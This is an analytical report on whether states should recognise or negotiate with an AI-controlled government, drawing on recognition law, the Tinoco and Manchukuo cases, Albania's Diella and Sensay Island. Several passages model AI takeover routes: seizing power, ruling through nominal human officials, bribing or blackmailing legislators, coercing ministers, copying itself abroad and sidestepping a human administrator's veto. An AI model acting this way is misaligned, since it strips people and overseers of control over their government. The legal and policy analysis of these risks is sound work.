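# Whether States Should Recognise or Negotiate with an AI-Controlled Government

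## What recognition means and what an AI-controlled regime would be

In international law, recognition is one state's acceptance of the legal standing of another state, or of the body that speaks for that state. It becomes contentious after coups, revolutions and disputed elections, when other states have to decide whose ambassador to receive and whose signature to accept on agreements. An AI-controlled regime is a government in which an AI system makes the decisive choices and no human office-holder can in practice overrule it. No country has one as of October 2026. If one appeared, other states would face a new form of this problem, and could recognise the regime, deal with it while withholding recognition, shun it, or try to remove it.

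These options overlap, so a yes or no is not an adequate answer. In February 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's parliament, as the country's interim president and called Nicolás Maduro's government illegitimate. Yet it continued to deal with Maduro's government. The UK Supreme Court noted in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) that the British ambassador stayed in Caracas and Maduro's ambassador stayed in London. Britain also declined to give Guaidó's envoy diplomatic status.

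### States and governments

The usual definition of a state comes from the International Conference of American States' *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Only 16 countries, all in the Americas, had ratified it by May 2016, but the American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes it as generally regarded as the standard definition. Article 1 has four criteria:

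- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- government
- capacity to enter into relations with other states

The third criterion requires a government but does not specify which one or what kind, so a state continues to exist when a coup replaces its government. Under Article 3, a state's political existence also does not depend on recognition by other states.

When the Taliban took Kabul, Lukas Kleinert pointed out in *Recognition of a Taliban Government?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) that Afghanistan might change its name but would remain the same legal entity, because its people and territory had not changed. So if the United States froze the Afghan central bank's assets, the money would still belong to Afghanistan, and the only open question would be who could draw on it. A revolution also does not by itself end the functions of diplomats already in post.

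This carries over fairly directly to AI-controlled governments, although none of it was written with them in mind. A country that fell under AI control would still be a state. Its people would keep their nationality, and it would still own its reserves abroad. A foreign ministry that refused to recognise the regime would be refusing to accept it as the country's representative, which would not affect the country's statehood.

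In principle, recognition also differs from approval. In March 1951 the British Foreign Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the House of Commons that recognition should follow once a new regime met the legal conditions, chiefly control of the territory, and should not depend on whether Britain approved of its character. Diplomatic relations were separate and wholly discretionary. The public mostly ignored the distinction between recognition and approval.

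### Why many states say they recognise only states

On 27 September 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would no longer issue declarations of recognition when a government came to power by coup or revolution. He called recognition insulting because it let foreigners judge another country's internal affairs. Mexico would instead decide only whether to keep its diplomats in the country and whether to go on accepting that country's diplomats. Philip Jessup's *The Estrada Doctrine* (1931) describes a case in which a revolution succeeds in State X and other governments debate whether to recognise the new rulers, while the Mexican embassy stays open and expresses no opinion.

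Estrada was reacting against a proposal by Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, that states refuse to recognise a revolutionary government until an election confirmed it. Tobar hoped to make coups less rewarding. Five Central American republics wrote a version of his rule into a treaty in 1907, as Islam recounts in *The Murky State Practice on Recognition of Governments* (2022). Jessup doubted that the policy had worked, since revolutions continued. He also saw its effect on small countries in the Caribbean area, where a new government had little chance of surviving without recognition, above all from Washington.

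Many states have since moved towards Mexico's position. Islam lists Switzerland in 1945, France and Belgium in 1965, the United States during the 1970s and Australia in 1988. Britain changed its policy in April 1980. In a written answer in Hansard (1980), the Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, explained that people had read British recognition as approval, and that where a new regime was violating human rights it had "not sufficed" to call the announcement a neutral formality. From then on Britain would recognise only states, and would decide its dealings with unconstitutional regimes based on whether they controlled the territory and seemed likely to go on doing so. A month later he explained, also in Hansard, that people would have to infer a regime's status from Britain's dealings with it.

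A state that announced its recognition of an AI-controlled regime would face a severe form of Carrington's difficulty. Many people would take the announcement as an endorsement of rule by machine, whatever the state's legal advisers had written, so states would be tempted to make no announcement.

But saying nothing about recognition only works while there is one body to deal with, as Jessup saw within a year of Estrada's announcement. If the old government holds the capital and the rebels hold everything else, diplomats have to choose whom to see. If a payment to the state falls due during the fighting, the payer has to decide who gets it.

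English judges faced the second of these problems in the Venezuelan case. The Bank of England held gold worth about $1.95 billion for Venezuela's central bank, and two rival boards, one appointed by Maduro and one by Guaidó, each claimed the right to give instructions about it. Deutsche Bank, faced with the same rival claims, had paid a further $120 million or so to court-appointed receivers. British courts follow the executive on who governs a foreign state, so that the two do not take conflicting positions. The government had described its recognition of Guaidó as a "case specific exception" to the 1980 policy, and it stood by that recognition when the court asked. According to Twenty Essex, a London barristers' chambers, this meant that Guaidó was interim president for legal proceedings in England and Maduro had no recognised status as president "for any purpose". Britain had made a similar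 exception for Libya in 2011.

If ministers don't say which government they recognise, someone else has to decide. In one case Islam describes, a British court had to determine whether Sierra Leone's military junta was the government that owned a telecoms company, and found that it was not. Islam's larger complaint is that a state with a policy of never recognising governments gives up a way to side with an elected one. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, foreign governments condemned the generals, but none of them formally recognised the rival National Unity Government, formed largely from elected members of parliament, in its early period.

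An AI-controlled regime that took power against resistance would probably face a rival government of ministers who had escaped abroad, with a constitutional claim to power and an interest in the national reserves. States that say they recognise only states, not governments, would then have to choose between the two or leave the choice to their judges.

### The steps of engagement

Formal recognition is one of several dealings that a state can have with a disputed regime. They run, roughly, from the least committing to the most:

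1. Contact: messages, a hotline, a meeting between officials.
2. Humanitarian arrangements, such as access for food, medicine and aid workers, or the evacuation of foreigners.
3. Trade, along with the payment channels that trade needs.
4. Binding agreements, from a ceasefire to a treaty. These require someone on the other side who can commit the country.
5. Diplomatic relations, with accredited envoys and embassies.
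6. Formal recognition, an express statement that the regime is the country's government. Some states have offered a weaker "de facto" version, which accepts that the regime is in charge without affirming that it got there lawfully. Some lawyers hold that a state can take this version back, Kleinert notes.
7. The country's seat at the United Nations. No single state can grant this one. A Credentials Committee of nine members examines the delegates' papers, and the General Assembly votes if a member objects.

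No rule obliges a state to take these steps in order or to take all of them. For example, close to 60 states had recognised Venezuela's Guaidó by July 2019, according to Opinio Juris' *Recognition of Governments* (2019), but they meant very different things by recognition.

| State | Treated Guaidó's envoy as Venezuela's representative | Withdrew the status of Maduro's ambassador | Guaidó's envoy took over the embassy |
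|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panama | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom, Germany | No, only as his personal envoy | No | No |

The German foreign minister called the recognition of Guaidó a political decision and said that Germany would not withdraw recognition from Maduro, who remained in control. Opinio Juris concluded that most of the recognising states had probably used legal language to back the opposition, without meaning to change anyone's legal status.

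International organisations also split. The UN's Credentials Committee kept Maduro's delegates. The head of the International Monetary Fund said she would follow whatever a large majority of its members decided. The Inter-American Development Bank seated Guaidó's representative in March, and the Organization of American States approved his ambassador in June by 19 votes to 8, with 6 abstentions. When the new ambassador invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit Venezuela, the commission asked him to guarantee its entry, transport and security, which he could not do because Maduro controlled the territory.

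The episode is relevant to any plan to respond to an AI takeover by recognising the displaced human government. Recognition could give that government the country's gold and embassies, but outsiders would still need an understanding with whatever was running the country to get an inspector or an aid convoy across the border.

In international law, a state can recognise a government through its conduct, without saying so expressly, and Britain's 1980 policy relies on this kind of inference. If a state traded with an AI-controlled regime and signed agreements with it on ordinary terms, others, including the state's own courts, might conclude that it had accepted the regime as a government. To avoid this, the state would have to say plainly that its dealings did not amount to recognition, and keep some of them visibly different from normal relations between governments.

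The alternatives to engagement are isolation, sanctions and force. Isolation means refusing most or all of the steps above. Sanctions go further and penalise the regime, for instance by freezing assets or banning exports. States often combine both with engagement. A government may freeze a regime's money while permitting medicine to reach its people and keeping a channel open to its officials. Force is harder to combine with other measures, and Article 8 of the Montevideo Convention denies every state the right to intervene in another's affairs. The United States nonetheless used force against Maduro in January 2026. Power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, and the apparatus of his government remained, as a speaker at Chatham House observed.

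### Four routes to an AI-controlled regime

How the AI system came to govern would affect which of these responses were lawful and which were sensible. There are four broad routes.

Lawful delegation could produce an AI-controlled regime if a parliament or a constitutional amendment hands decisions to an AI system, perhaps one ministry at a time, until no official can in practice reverse them. A government is not AI-controlled if the system only advises ministers or if a minister can cancel its orders. The point at which officials lose the power to overrule the system may be hard to date.

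Under existing law, this route would give the regime its strongest claim to be the government. Pavlopoulos (2024), in *The Identity of Governments in International Law*, argues that since the early 1990s state practice has favoured the claimant with a constitutional title, even over a rival that controls the country, and that a government need not be democratic to qualify. Carrington's policy is consistent with this, since it required Britain to consider its dealings with a regime only after an unconstitutional change. If the change were constitutional, foreign ministries might never have to make a decision, and embassies would stay open by default.

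Pavlopoulos describes a claimant to government as "a person or collectivity of persons". He was writing about human rulers and does not discuss AI, so he probably did not intend the phrase to exclude it. Still, a lawyer who wanted to resist an AI-controlled regime would start with that wording, and one who wanted to maintain relations would reply that the humans who had delegated the power still held the offices.

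In a **seizure of power**, an AI system takes control against the constitution, alone or with human allies. If those allies could still overrule it afterwards, they would hold power and the regime would be an ordinary dictatorship that uses AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, suggests that a seizure could happen through civil war, if AI systems living inside existing states had fewer rights than humans, or none, and fought over it. He thinks this is most likely in weak states, because research on human civil wars finds that weak political institutions make a country more vulnerable to them.

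Foreign governments know this route best, since it resembles a coup or a revolution. Under Tobar's rule, they would refuse recognition until the people had voted, while under Estrada's they would keep their embassies open and say nothing about recognition. This route is also the most likely to leave two bodies claiming to govern.

In a **nominal human government**, officials keep their titles and sign what the AI system decides. A president still gives speeches and ambassadors still present their credentials, so outsiders might not know for years that an AI system is in control. Even if they did, the usual legal questions would fit poorly, because a body has to claim to be the government before it can count as one, and here only the humans make that claim. Pavlopoulos gives an example of power without office in Muammar Qadhafi, who had apparently renounced his governmental functions in Libya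 but kept a claim to govern by commanding the armed forces. An AI system that gave orders to an army might look similar, but one that worked entirely through other people's signatures would not.

The law disqualifies governments that merely carry out the decisions of a foreign entity. This rule would cover a cabinet that obeyed an AI system controlled by another state, or perhaps by a foreign company, but it would not clearly cover a cabinet that obeyed a system on its own servers. Under existing doctrine, a nominal human government would therefore probably count as a normal one, and any objection would need other grounds.

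An AI-controlled regime could be a new state founded by or for AI systems. Goldstein describes how AI systems might build one gradually, starting with small joint actions such as strikes at the companies that use their labour. They then pool money for shared projects, set up schemes for mutual protection, and eventually levy taxes backed by force. He also considers humans deliberately founding such a state, with democratic rules, to make war less likely. He notes that AI systems could also form their own state after winning a civil war.

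This is the only route that would raise the question of recognising a *state*, so all four Montevideo criteria would apply. The criteria of government and capacity for foreign relations might be easy to meet. It is unsettled whether software can be a permanent population when its members can copy themselves or run in another country's data centres, and Goldstein himself observes that AI systems may have no cities or physical territory. Wrongly recognising a state would also be harder to correct than wrongly recognising a government. Under Article 6 of the convention, recognition of a state is "unconditional and irrevocable", whereas if a government loses recognition, as Qadhafi's did in London in 2011, somebody else can represent the state.

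## Albania's AI minister and Sensay Island: machines given public office

Albania was the first country to give an AI system a ministerial title. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot with the face and voice of a well-known actor. Rama planned to hand it decisions on public contracts step by step, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Lawful delegation to an AI system might well begin this way, with an elected leader working through existing institutions, though in Albania it has not gone far.

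### What Albania gave Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians obtain official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried Diella's digital seal. The government's web page on Diella gives its title as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and its mission as improving access to services, digitising paperwork and expanding the use of AI in critical sectors. The page does not mention who supervises the system or public procurement, the task that made Diella famous.

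Rama presented the appointment as a way to fight corruption, promising tenders "100% free of corruption". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), took this to mean that Diella would assess each bid itself. Rama later told the New York Times that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, whereas Albania is a country of cousins, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

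The president's decree did much less than this. Bajram Begaj issued it on 12 September, and its second article made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, in AI World's translation. When Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet three days later, Diella was not on the list, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). DW cites Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister had no constitutional basis. The opposition called even the clause about Rama's responsibility unconstitutional, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

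On 18 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar defended the appointment. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members walked out. Legally, the appointment only gave the prime minister one extra responsibility. Two weeks into the experiment, AlgorithmWatch judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was "not really part of the government".

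By mid-October the government had released no details of the system's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

Diella's first serious legal trouble came from Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice it uses. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but says she did not agree to become a minister. She sought €1 million in damages and an order suspending the use of her image. DW reported in February 2026 that she was suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama. Diella was not a defendant because it has no legal existence. The administrative court in Tirana refused to immediately suspend the system but let the case continue.

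A year after the appointment, the procurement project was still in development. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella and that the appointment had led to a case in the Constitutional Court. Investigators were also looking into whether the agency AKSHI had rigged tenders. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, heads of the agency face accusations, but no court has convicted them. The summary does not list the contract for Diella among the suspect tenders.

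In late 2026 Rama presented a reform under which a central purchasing body would run tenders for ministries. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business to spare bidders the paperwork. A second system, Gjoni, would join Diella. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, says people would go on making the decisions. Diella's role had therefore shrunk from deciding who wins contracts to helping the people who decide. Rama also said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

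### A council of chatbots and a party leader

Sensay Island, in the Philippine province of Palawan, nominally goes further than Albania. Dan Thomson, founder of the AI company Sensay, has declared it a micronation, a self-proclaimed country that no state recognises. Its government is a council of chatbots modelled on historical figures. According to the Croatian news site tportal, which retells CNN's account of May 2026, citizens are supposed to propose ideas, the council to debate and vote on them, and humans to carry out the result.

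The council has eight members, according to Webmasto, a Turkish site that also relays CNN. A copy of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius is president and a copy of Winston Churchill is prime minister. Others imitate Sun Tzu, Nelson Mandela and Eleanor Roosevelt.

The council currently governs only a caretaker. Thomson claims that about 12,000 people have expressed interest in residency, which is due to start in 2027, but he has room for only about 30 villas and expects most participants to join online. The island is clearly not a state under the Montevideo criteria. It has no permanent population, a council with authority over one person is hardly a government, and the island lies inside the Philippines.

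In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would lead it. TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster's English-language outlet, points out that the party has no seats in the national legislature and must still name a human representative for official filings. The outlet calls Diella "a supervised workflow tool".

### Who can overrule the system

In Albania, a machine holds a government title but people make the decisions, which is the reverse of a nominally human government controlled by an AI. A foreign ministry that relied on titles would misjudge both cases. It would do better to find out who can reject the system's decisions, who can switch it off or replace it, and whose signature makes a decision binding.

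In Albania, officials can reject what Diella produces, and the prime minister is accountable for whether it works. A judge may also be able to suspend it. The Tirana court rejected Bisha's request, but it treated suspension as something a claimant could ask for. If Diella still depends on models from Microsoft and OpenAI, those companies could probably disable it by withdrawing them. Similar dependence would be a serious weakness for an AI-controlled regime, because whoever supplied its computing could threaten to cut it off, and other states could argue that the supplier was the real government.

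The weak point of Sensay Island's government is that its AI council relies on a human administrator to carry out its decisions. Thomson admits that it is very hard to find someone without personal ambitions who will do this. An administrator who refused would block the council's vote, since the chatbots have no other way to act. Thomson also suggests that AI could in theory hold its own crypto wallets and bank cards and hire people. A council with its own money could dismiss the administrator and pay somebody else, which would considerably weaken the human veto. He would let citizens vote to replace an AI leader, but that protects them only if whoever operates the system has to carry out the replacement.

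Officials who never use their formal right to overrule an AI system may also lose the ability to use it well. For example, if a system ranks thousands of procurement bids a year and officials approve the top one each time, they may no longer have the staff or knowledge to judge when to refuse. A record of officials rejecting the system's choices and those rejections holding, or a month-long test of running the office without the system, would be better evidence of human control than the formal right. Rama's promise of manual checks would be easier to assess if Albania published such records or test results.

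### Could an AI system bind a state?

A foreign government that wants an agreement needs to know who can consent on the other state's behalf. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the rules. Article 2 defines "full powers" as a document from a state's competent authority that designates "a person or persons" to represent the state in negotiating, adopting or authenticating a treaty's text, or in expressing consent to be bound.

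Under Article 7, a person can represent the state by producing a document called full powers. The document is unnecessary if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that they meant to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it, because their office authorises them to perform every act in concluding a treaty. An ambassador's office is enough only for adopting the text of a treaty with the host country, so an ambassador normally needs full powers to sign a binding agreement.

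Diella holds none of the three offices. To sign for Albania it would need full powers, a document that would have to name something Albanian law does not treat as a person. The convention does not define "person", but its drafters were surely thinking of human beings, and Article 7 refers to the representative as "he". Two states that wanted to accept an AI system's signature might argue that their shared intention was enough. Under Article 8, a state can also later confirm an act by someone who had no authority to represent it, so a human minister could validate a doubtful signature, though a cautious partner would ask for a human signature at the start.

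That makes the rule on full powers a weak safeguard. A treaty binds the state regardless of who devised its terms. An AI system could choose the negotiating position, draft the text and decide when to accept it. It would need only one cooperative foreign minister to sign, and the other side's lawyers would find the papers in order.

A later human government also could not easily disown the agreement. Under Article 46, a state can invoke a breach of its own law on who may conclude treaties only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A minister who signed on a machine's advice has probably broken no such rule. If the system had threatened the minister, the government could rely on Article 51, which deprives consent of legal effect when it was obtained by coercing the state's representative. But a minister who signs because the system is usually right, or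 because the rest of the cabinet defers to it, has not been coerced.

Anyone negotiating with an AI-controlled regime would therefore find it fairly easy to get a valid signature. It would be much harder to find out whether the system that decides whether to carry out the agreement intends to comply, and whether any human could make it comply, and full powers have no bearing on either question.

### The argument from lawful handover

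Suppose a parliament amends its constitution by the required majority, so that an AI system's decisions on the budget and defence bind ministers. The same president stays in office, and foreign ambassadors remain accredited. Nobody has seized power, and no rival government has formed abroad. Under a policy like Carrington's, the amendment would not prompt foreign states to review their dealings, because the change was constitutional. Relations would continue without any act of recognition.

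On this argument, whether states should recognise an AI-controlled government is the wrong question to start with. Governments that objected would have to act, for example by recalling an ambassador or breaking off relations. They would be free to do so, but they would have to justify this to their exporters and to their citizens living in the country, and other governments might not join them. Even breaking off diplomatic relations would leave most existing treaties in force, because under Article 63 of the Vienna Convention it does not in itself affect them.

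The reaction to Diella fits this pattern to a limited extent. A month after the appointment, the president of the European Commission told an investment forum in Tirana that Albania was one of the EU's most dependable partners, and presented AI as a key part of the region's integration into the single market, according to the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). In September 2026 Rama promoted Diella before the UN General Assembly, the Kosovo newspaper Zëri reported (*Rama*, 2026). Diella decided nothing of importance, so foreign governments had little to object to. But in its early stages, a more serious handover might also look from abroad like one more digital reform by a friendly government.

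But formal legality can hide a loss of human control. Members of parliament may have approved the transfer without understanding it, or because the system bribed or blackmailed some of them, and a later parliament may be unable to reverse it. A legal power to repeal the amendment is of little use if the army's communications and the treasury's payments run through the system that the repeal would switch off. If the handover proceeds one ministry at a time, there may be no single vote to examine.

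A fair objection to this reply, in the spirit of Estrada, is that generals, party bosses and royal advisers have often held the power behind a lawful government, and other states have mostly dealt with whoever held office. If foreign ministries began investigating who really makes decisions in every capital, they would be judging other countries' internal affairs again. This is a strong objection to a general practice of looking behind governments, but it is weaker for an AI system, which may never age, quarrel with allies or die as a powerful adviser does. A people that gave up control to it by a lawful vote might therefore have no later chance to recover it.

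The legality of a handover gives states a good reason not to treat it as a coup, and to keep their embassies open while they find out what has happened. But it does not show whether the population can still change its government. States would need evidence that human control still works, and they would have the best chance of getting it before the handover was complete. The EU has that chance in Albania, which wants to join by 2030 and has pledged to align its laws with the EU's, including rules that require human oversight of high-risk AI. The EU can still make membership conditional on a working human override, which officials could not provide once they had lost the power to overrule the system.

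## Costa Rica under Tinoco and Manchukuo: who counts as the government

An AI system that seized a country could not point to a lawful handover, so its claim to be the government would rest on its control of the country. Two disputes from the years between the world wars show how much such control counts. In 1923 an arbitrator decided that a coup leader's regime had been the government of Costa Rica, even though Britain and the United States had refused to recognise it. Ten years later the League of Nations rejected Manchukuo, a state that the Japanese army had set up in north-eastern China, although it had ministries, revenues and a programme of reform.

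### The coup and the claims

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's Secretary of War, used the armed forces to remove President Alfredo González, whom he accused of seeking unconstitutional re-election. González took refuge in the American legation and then escaped to the United States. Tinoco called an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution in June. He governed until August 1919, when he resigned, citing ill health, and left for Europe. His government fell the next month, and the old constitution came back into force.

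In August 1920 the restored congress passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco, along with banknotes issued late in his rule. This threatened the holdings of two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 of the notes, each for 1,000 colones. The Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company held a concession to look for oil in four of the country's eight provinces, with exclusive rights for 50 years to whatever it found. Britain took up both claims and agreed with Costa Rica to send the dispute to William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States.

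Twenty states had recognised Tinoco's government, including Germany, Spain and Brazil. The United States had refused because he had taken power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy had followed its lead. Costa Rica had declared war on Germany under Tinoco but still could not sign the peace treaty at Versailles. Costa Rica's lawyers now argued that Britain could not claim rights from a government it had refused to recognise, and that a regime that had broken the constitution of 1871 could not bind the country at all.

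### Taft's test

Taft rejected both arguments in his award, which appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He began from the principle that a state keeps its obligations when its government changes, and then asked whether Tinoco had in fact governed. He considered whether everyone within the regime's reach recognised its control, whether any opposing force claimed to be the government in its place, and whether it did what governments usually do. For two years the courts had sat, the congress had legislated and nobody else had asserted power in the country. Even the official committee that wanted Tinoco indicted had conceded that the country applauded his election.

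Taft reasoned that the old constitution could not settle the question because a revolution sets it aside. If a new regime had to comply with the old constitution, no revolution could produce a government.

Taft treated recognition by other states as evidence of whether a regime controlled its country. If foreign ministries refuse recognition because they conclude, after examining a country, that a regime does not control it, their refusal is a good reason to doubt its control. But Washington had refused because of how Tinoco came to power, so its refusal revealed little about whether he was in charge.

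Taft also dismissed the estoppel argument. Estoppel stops a party from going back on a position when someone else has relied on it. Britain's refusal to recognise Tinoco had not led his successors to do anything they would not otherwise have done, so Britain was free to change its mind. A state could therefore probably withhold recognition from an AI-controlled regime for years and still insist later that the regime's contracts bound the country.

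Taft was considering a human dictator, but his test of effective control does not depend on whether the ruler is human. An AI system would pass it if officials carried out its decrees, courts sat under its authority and no rival operated inside the country.

Effective control is good evidence that a regime can carry out what it promises, but poor evidence that people want it in power. Taft took two quiet years as a sign that the people had accepted Tinoco. Yet Costa Rica's own lawyers said that opponents could neither have voted him out nor organised an armed force against him on Costa Rican soil, and Taft quoted this without treating it as a difficulty. Under an AI system that read every message and controlled every payment, the country would probably be just as quiet whether people accepted the regime or hated it.

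### Why the claims still failed

Having won the argument about Tinoco's status, Britain lost most of what it had asked for.

The bank's claim failed because of where the money went. In July 1919, when the regime was short of cash, its treasury deposited a million colones with the Royal Bank in irregular new notes. Taft traced the deposit to a credit of $200,000, which the treasury drew out in two cheques on 2 August. One gave Tinoco $100,000 for the expenses of his coming trip abroad. The other gave his brother José Joaquín $100,000, supposedly for four years' salary and expenses as minister to Italy. The bank knew that the regime was about to fall. Taft held that the bank had paid two individuals and had not supplied money to the government for its legitimate use.

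José Joaquín died in a street disturbance that August, and Costa Rica later sued his estate and obtained a $100,000 mortgage from his widow. Taft decided that Costa Rica could not both disown the debt and keep the mortgage, so he awarded the mortgage to the bank.

The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own law. Only his Chamber of Deputies had approved it, but the concession limited the company's future taxes, and the constitution of 1917 reserved decisions on tax to both chambers sitting together. Tinoco had vetoed an insurance company's tax exemption for that reason. Since his government could have refused to honour the concession, so could its successor.

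Under Taft's reasoning, therefore, a contract that an AI-controlled regime made in its population's name would bind that population only if the contract complied with the regime's own law and the money served a public purpose. The first condition offers little protection, because a competent AI system would be unlikely to make the procedural mistake that Tinoco's officials made, and a system with full control could change the law before signing.

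The second protection is stronger, but it has to be adapted to an AI. With a human ruler, one can ask whether the money went to the treasury or to him personally. An AI system has no personal finances, and the cost of running it is arguably a cost of government, like a president's salary. But if a foreign bank lent money in the regime's last weeks so that the system could copy itself to data centres abroad, the loan would look much like Tinoco's travel money, and a later human government would have a good case for refusing to repay it.

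### The case for recognition

The main argument for accepting an effective government is that other people need someone whose acts bind the state. Taft quoted the jurist Edwin Borchard, who wrote that when a regime is in general control of a country, its loans and contracts bind the nation, its treaties are generally valid, and its courts' judgments stand after it has gone. Without such a rule, a hospital under an AI-controlled regime might find no supplier willing to sell on credit. A neighbouring state could not rely on a border agreement outlasting the regime, and families might have to re-register marriages and land sales once it fell.

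Non-recognition can also hurt people who have no part in the dispute. Underhill and Pender, in *Recognition in Australian Private International Law*, imagine that a dangerous driver injures them in Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland, and that they sue in Australia. An Australian court would apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, but Australia regards it as part of Somalia, so the court might have to apply the law of a government that has no practical control there. The same could happen to someone injured by a driver, or owed money by a company, in a country under AI control.

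These are strong reasons for giving legal effect to a regime's everyday acts, but weaker reasons for recognising it fully. Britain never recognised Tinoco's government while he was in power, yet Taft treated it as capable of binding Costa Rica. Domestic courts usually follow their own ministers on recognition, so the difficulty is greatest there. A parliament could solve much of it by passing a law that validated ordinary transactions without recognising the regime. Underhill and Pender point to another remedy in the British approach, where judges look at whether a body carries out the functions of government if ministers have not said whom they recognise.

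Accepting that the regime can bind the country would also let it borrow against the future income of people who never agreed to its rule. One way to limit this is a public warning like the one the United States gave in February 1917, when it told its citizens that it would not support any claims arising from their dealings with Tinoco's group. Britain gave no such warning. A government facing an AI-controlled regime could issue a similar warning that exempts food and medicine but leaves long concessions at the investor's own risk.

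### Manchukuo: force and outside control

On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-run railway near the Chinese city of Mukden, now Shenyang. Japanese troops occupied the city within hours, according to *Manchuria 1931-32*, and went on to take all of Manchuria. EBSCO's *Japan Withdraws from the League of Nations* notes that the army began working towards a regime it could control even though the government in Tokyo had ordered it not to make more trouble. In February 1932 the new authorities proclaimed the independent state of Manchukuo, headed by Puyi, who had been China's last emperor as a child.

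The American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, had already sent China and Japan identical notes on 7 January 1932. They said that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by breaching the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. This became known as the Stimson doctrine. The League's Assembly took the same position in March.

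The League also sent a commission under a British peer, Lord Lytton, to find out what had happened. It reported that Japan had forcibly seized a large area of what was "indisputably Chinese territory", in the words of *Manchurian Dispute*, a press summary from 1932, and that the area had then become nominally independent. The commission found that Chinese officials headed the ministries, but Japanese officials and advisers held the key posts. Some of these Japanese officials and advisers had acted fairly independently at first, and the commission did not think they took orders from Tokyo. But on all important questions they increasingly had to follow the Japanese authorities on the spot. The regime relied for its survival on the Japanese troops occupying the country. A Japanese company managed the railways, and one Japanese general served as ambassador, head of the consular service and commander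 of the army.

The commission concluded that Manchukuo could not have been created without Japanese troops and officials, and so did not result from "a genuine and spontaneous independence movement", as Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quotes it. The many written complaints it received supported this conclusion, and *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report* says the commission judged the regime unwelcome to the population. The commission reached this view even though it thought several of Manchukuo's promised reforms would be desirable throughout China. Lower taxes and honest administration would have been good, but they were not evidence that the regime was independent.

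On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report based on these findings and called on members not to recognise Manchukuo, either in law or in fact. Forty-two states voted in favour, Japan voted against and Siam abstained. Japan walked out and soon announced that it was leaving the League. Manchukuo lasted until the Soviet army overran it in 1945, but the refusal to recognise it preserved China's legal claim to the territory.

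The League thus had two objections to Manchukuo, and either could have stood alone. One was that Japan had created it by unlawful force, and the other was that outsiders made its decisions. The first would rarely apply to an AI-controlled regime. The Pact of Paris prohibited war between states, so a system that took over its own country would not have broken it, just as Tinoco had not broken international law by overthrowing González. Stimson's objection would become relevant if a foreign army installed the system, or if the regime conquered a neighbour and asked the world to accept the result. (How far states now have a legal duty to refuse in such cases is a later development.)

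The comparison with Manchukuo is also limited because Manchukuo claimed to be a new state on China's territory, whereas an AI system that took over an existing country would raise only the question of who counts as its government. The objection about outside control applies in both cases.

### Would an AI system be an outside controller?

The rule against foreign control would probably not apply to an AI system that ran on a country's own servers and answered to nobody abroad. Nothing in the rule makes a ruler foreign for being non-human, though many citizens would surely see a machine ruler as alien.

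The harder cases involve AI systems with connections abroad. Pavlopoulos describes a demanding standard, under which influence is not enough and foreign control must permanently override the regime's decision-making across a wide range of matters.

An AI-controlled regime might run on hardware in another country's data centres. That alone would not make it a puppet, just as keeping gold in London does not make a government one. But if the host used the threat of switching the system off to dictate the regime's budget and foreign policy, the regime would start to resemble Manchukuo. The case is harder if the host could switch the system off but has never used that power. Lytton's commission gave weight to Japan's having the means to apply irresistible pressure, which would count against such a regime. A court that required proof of actual direction might still treat it as independent.

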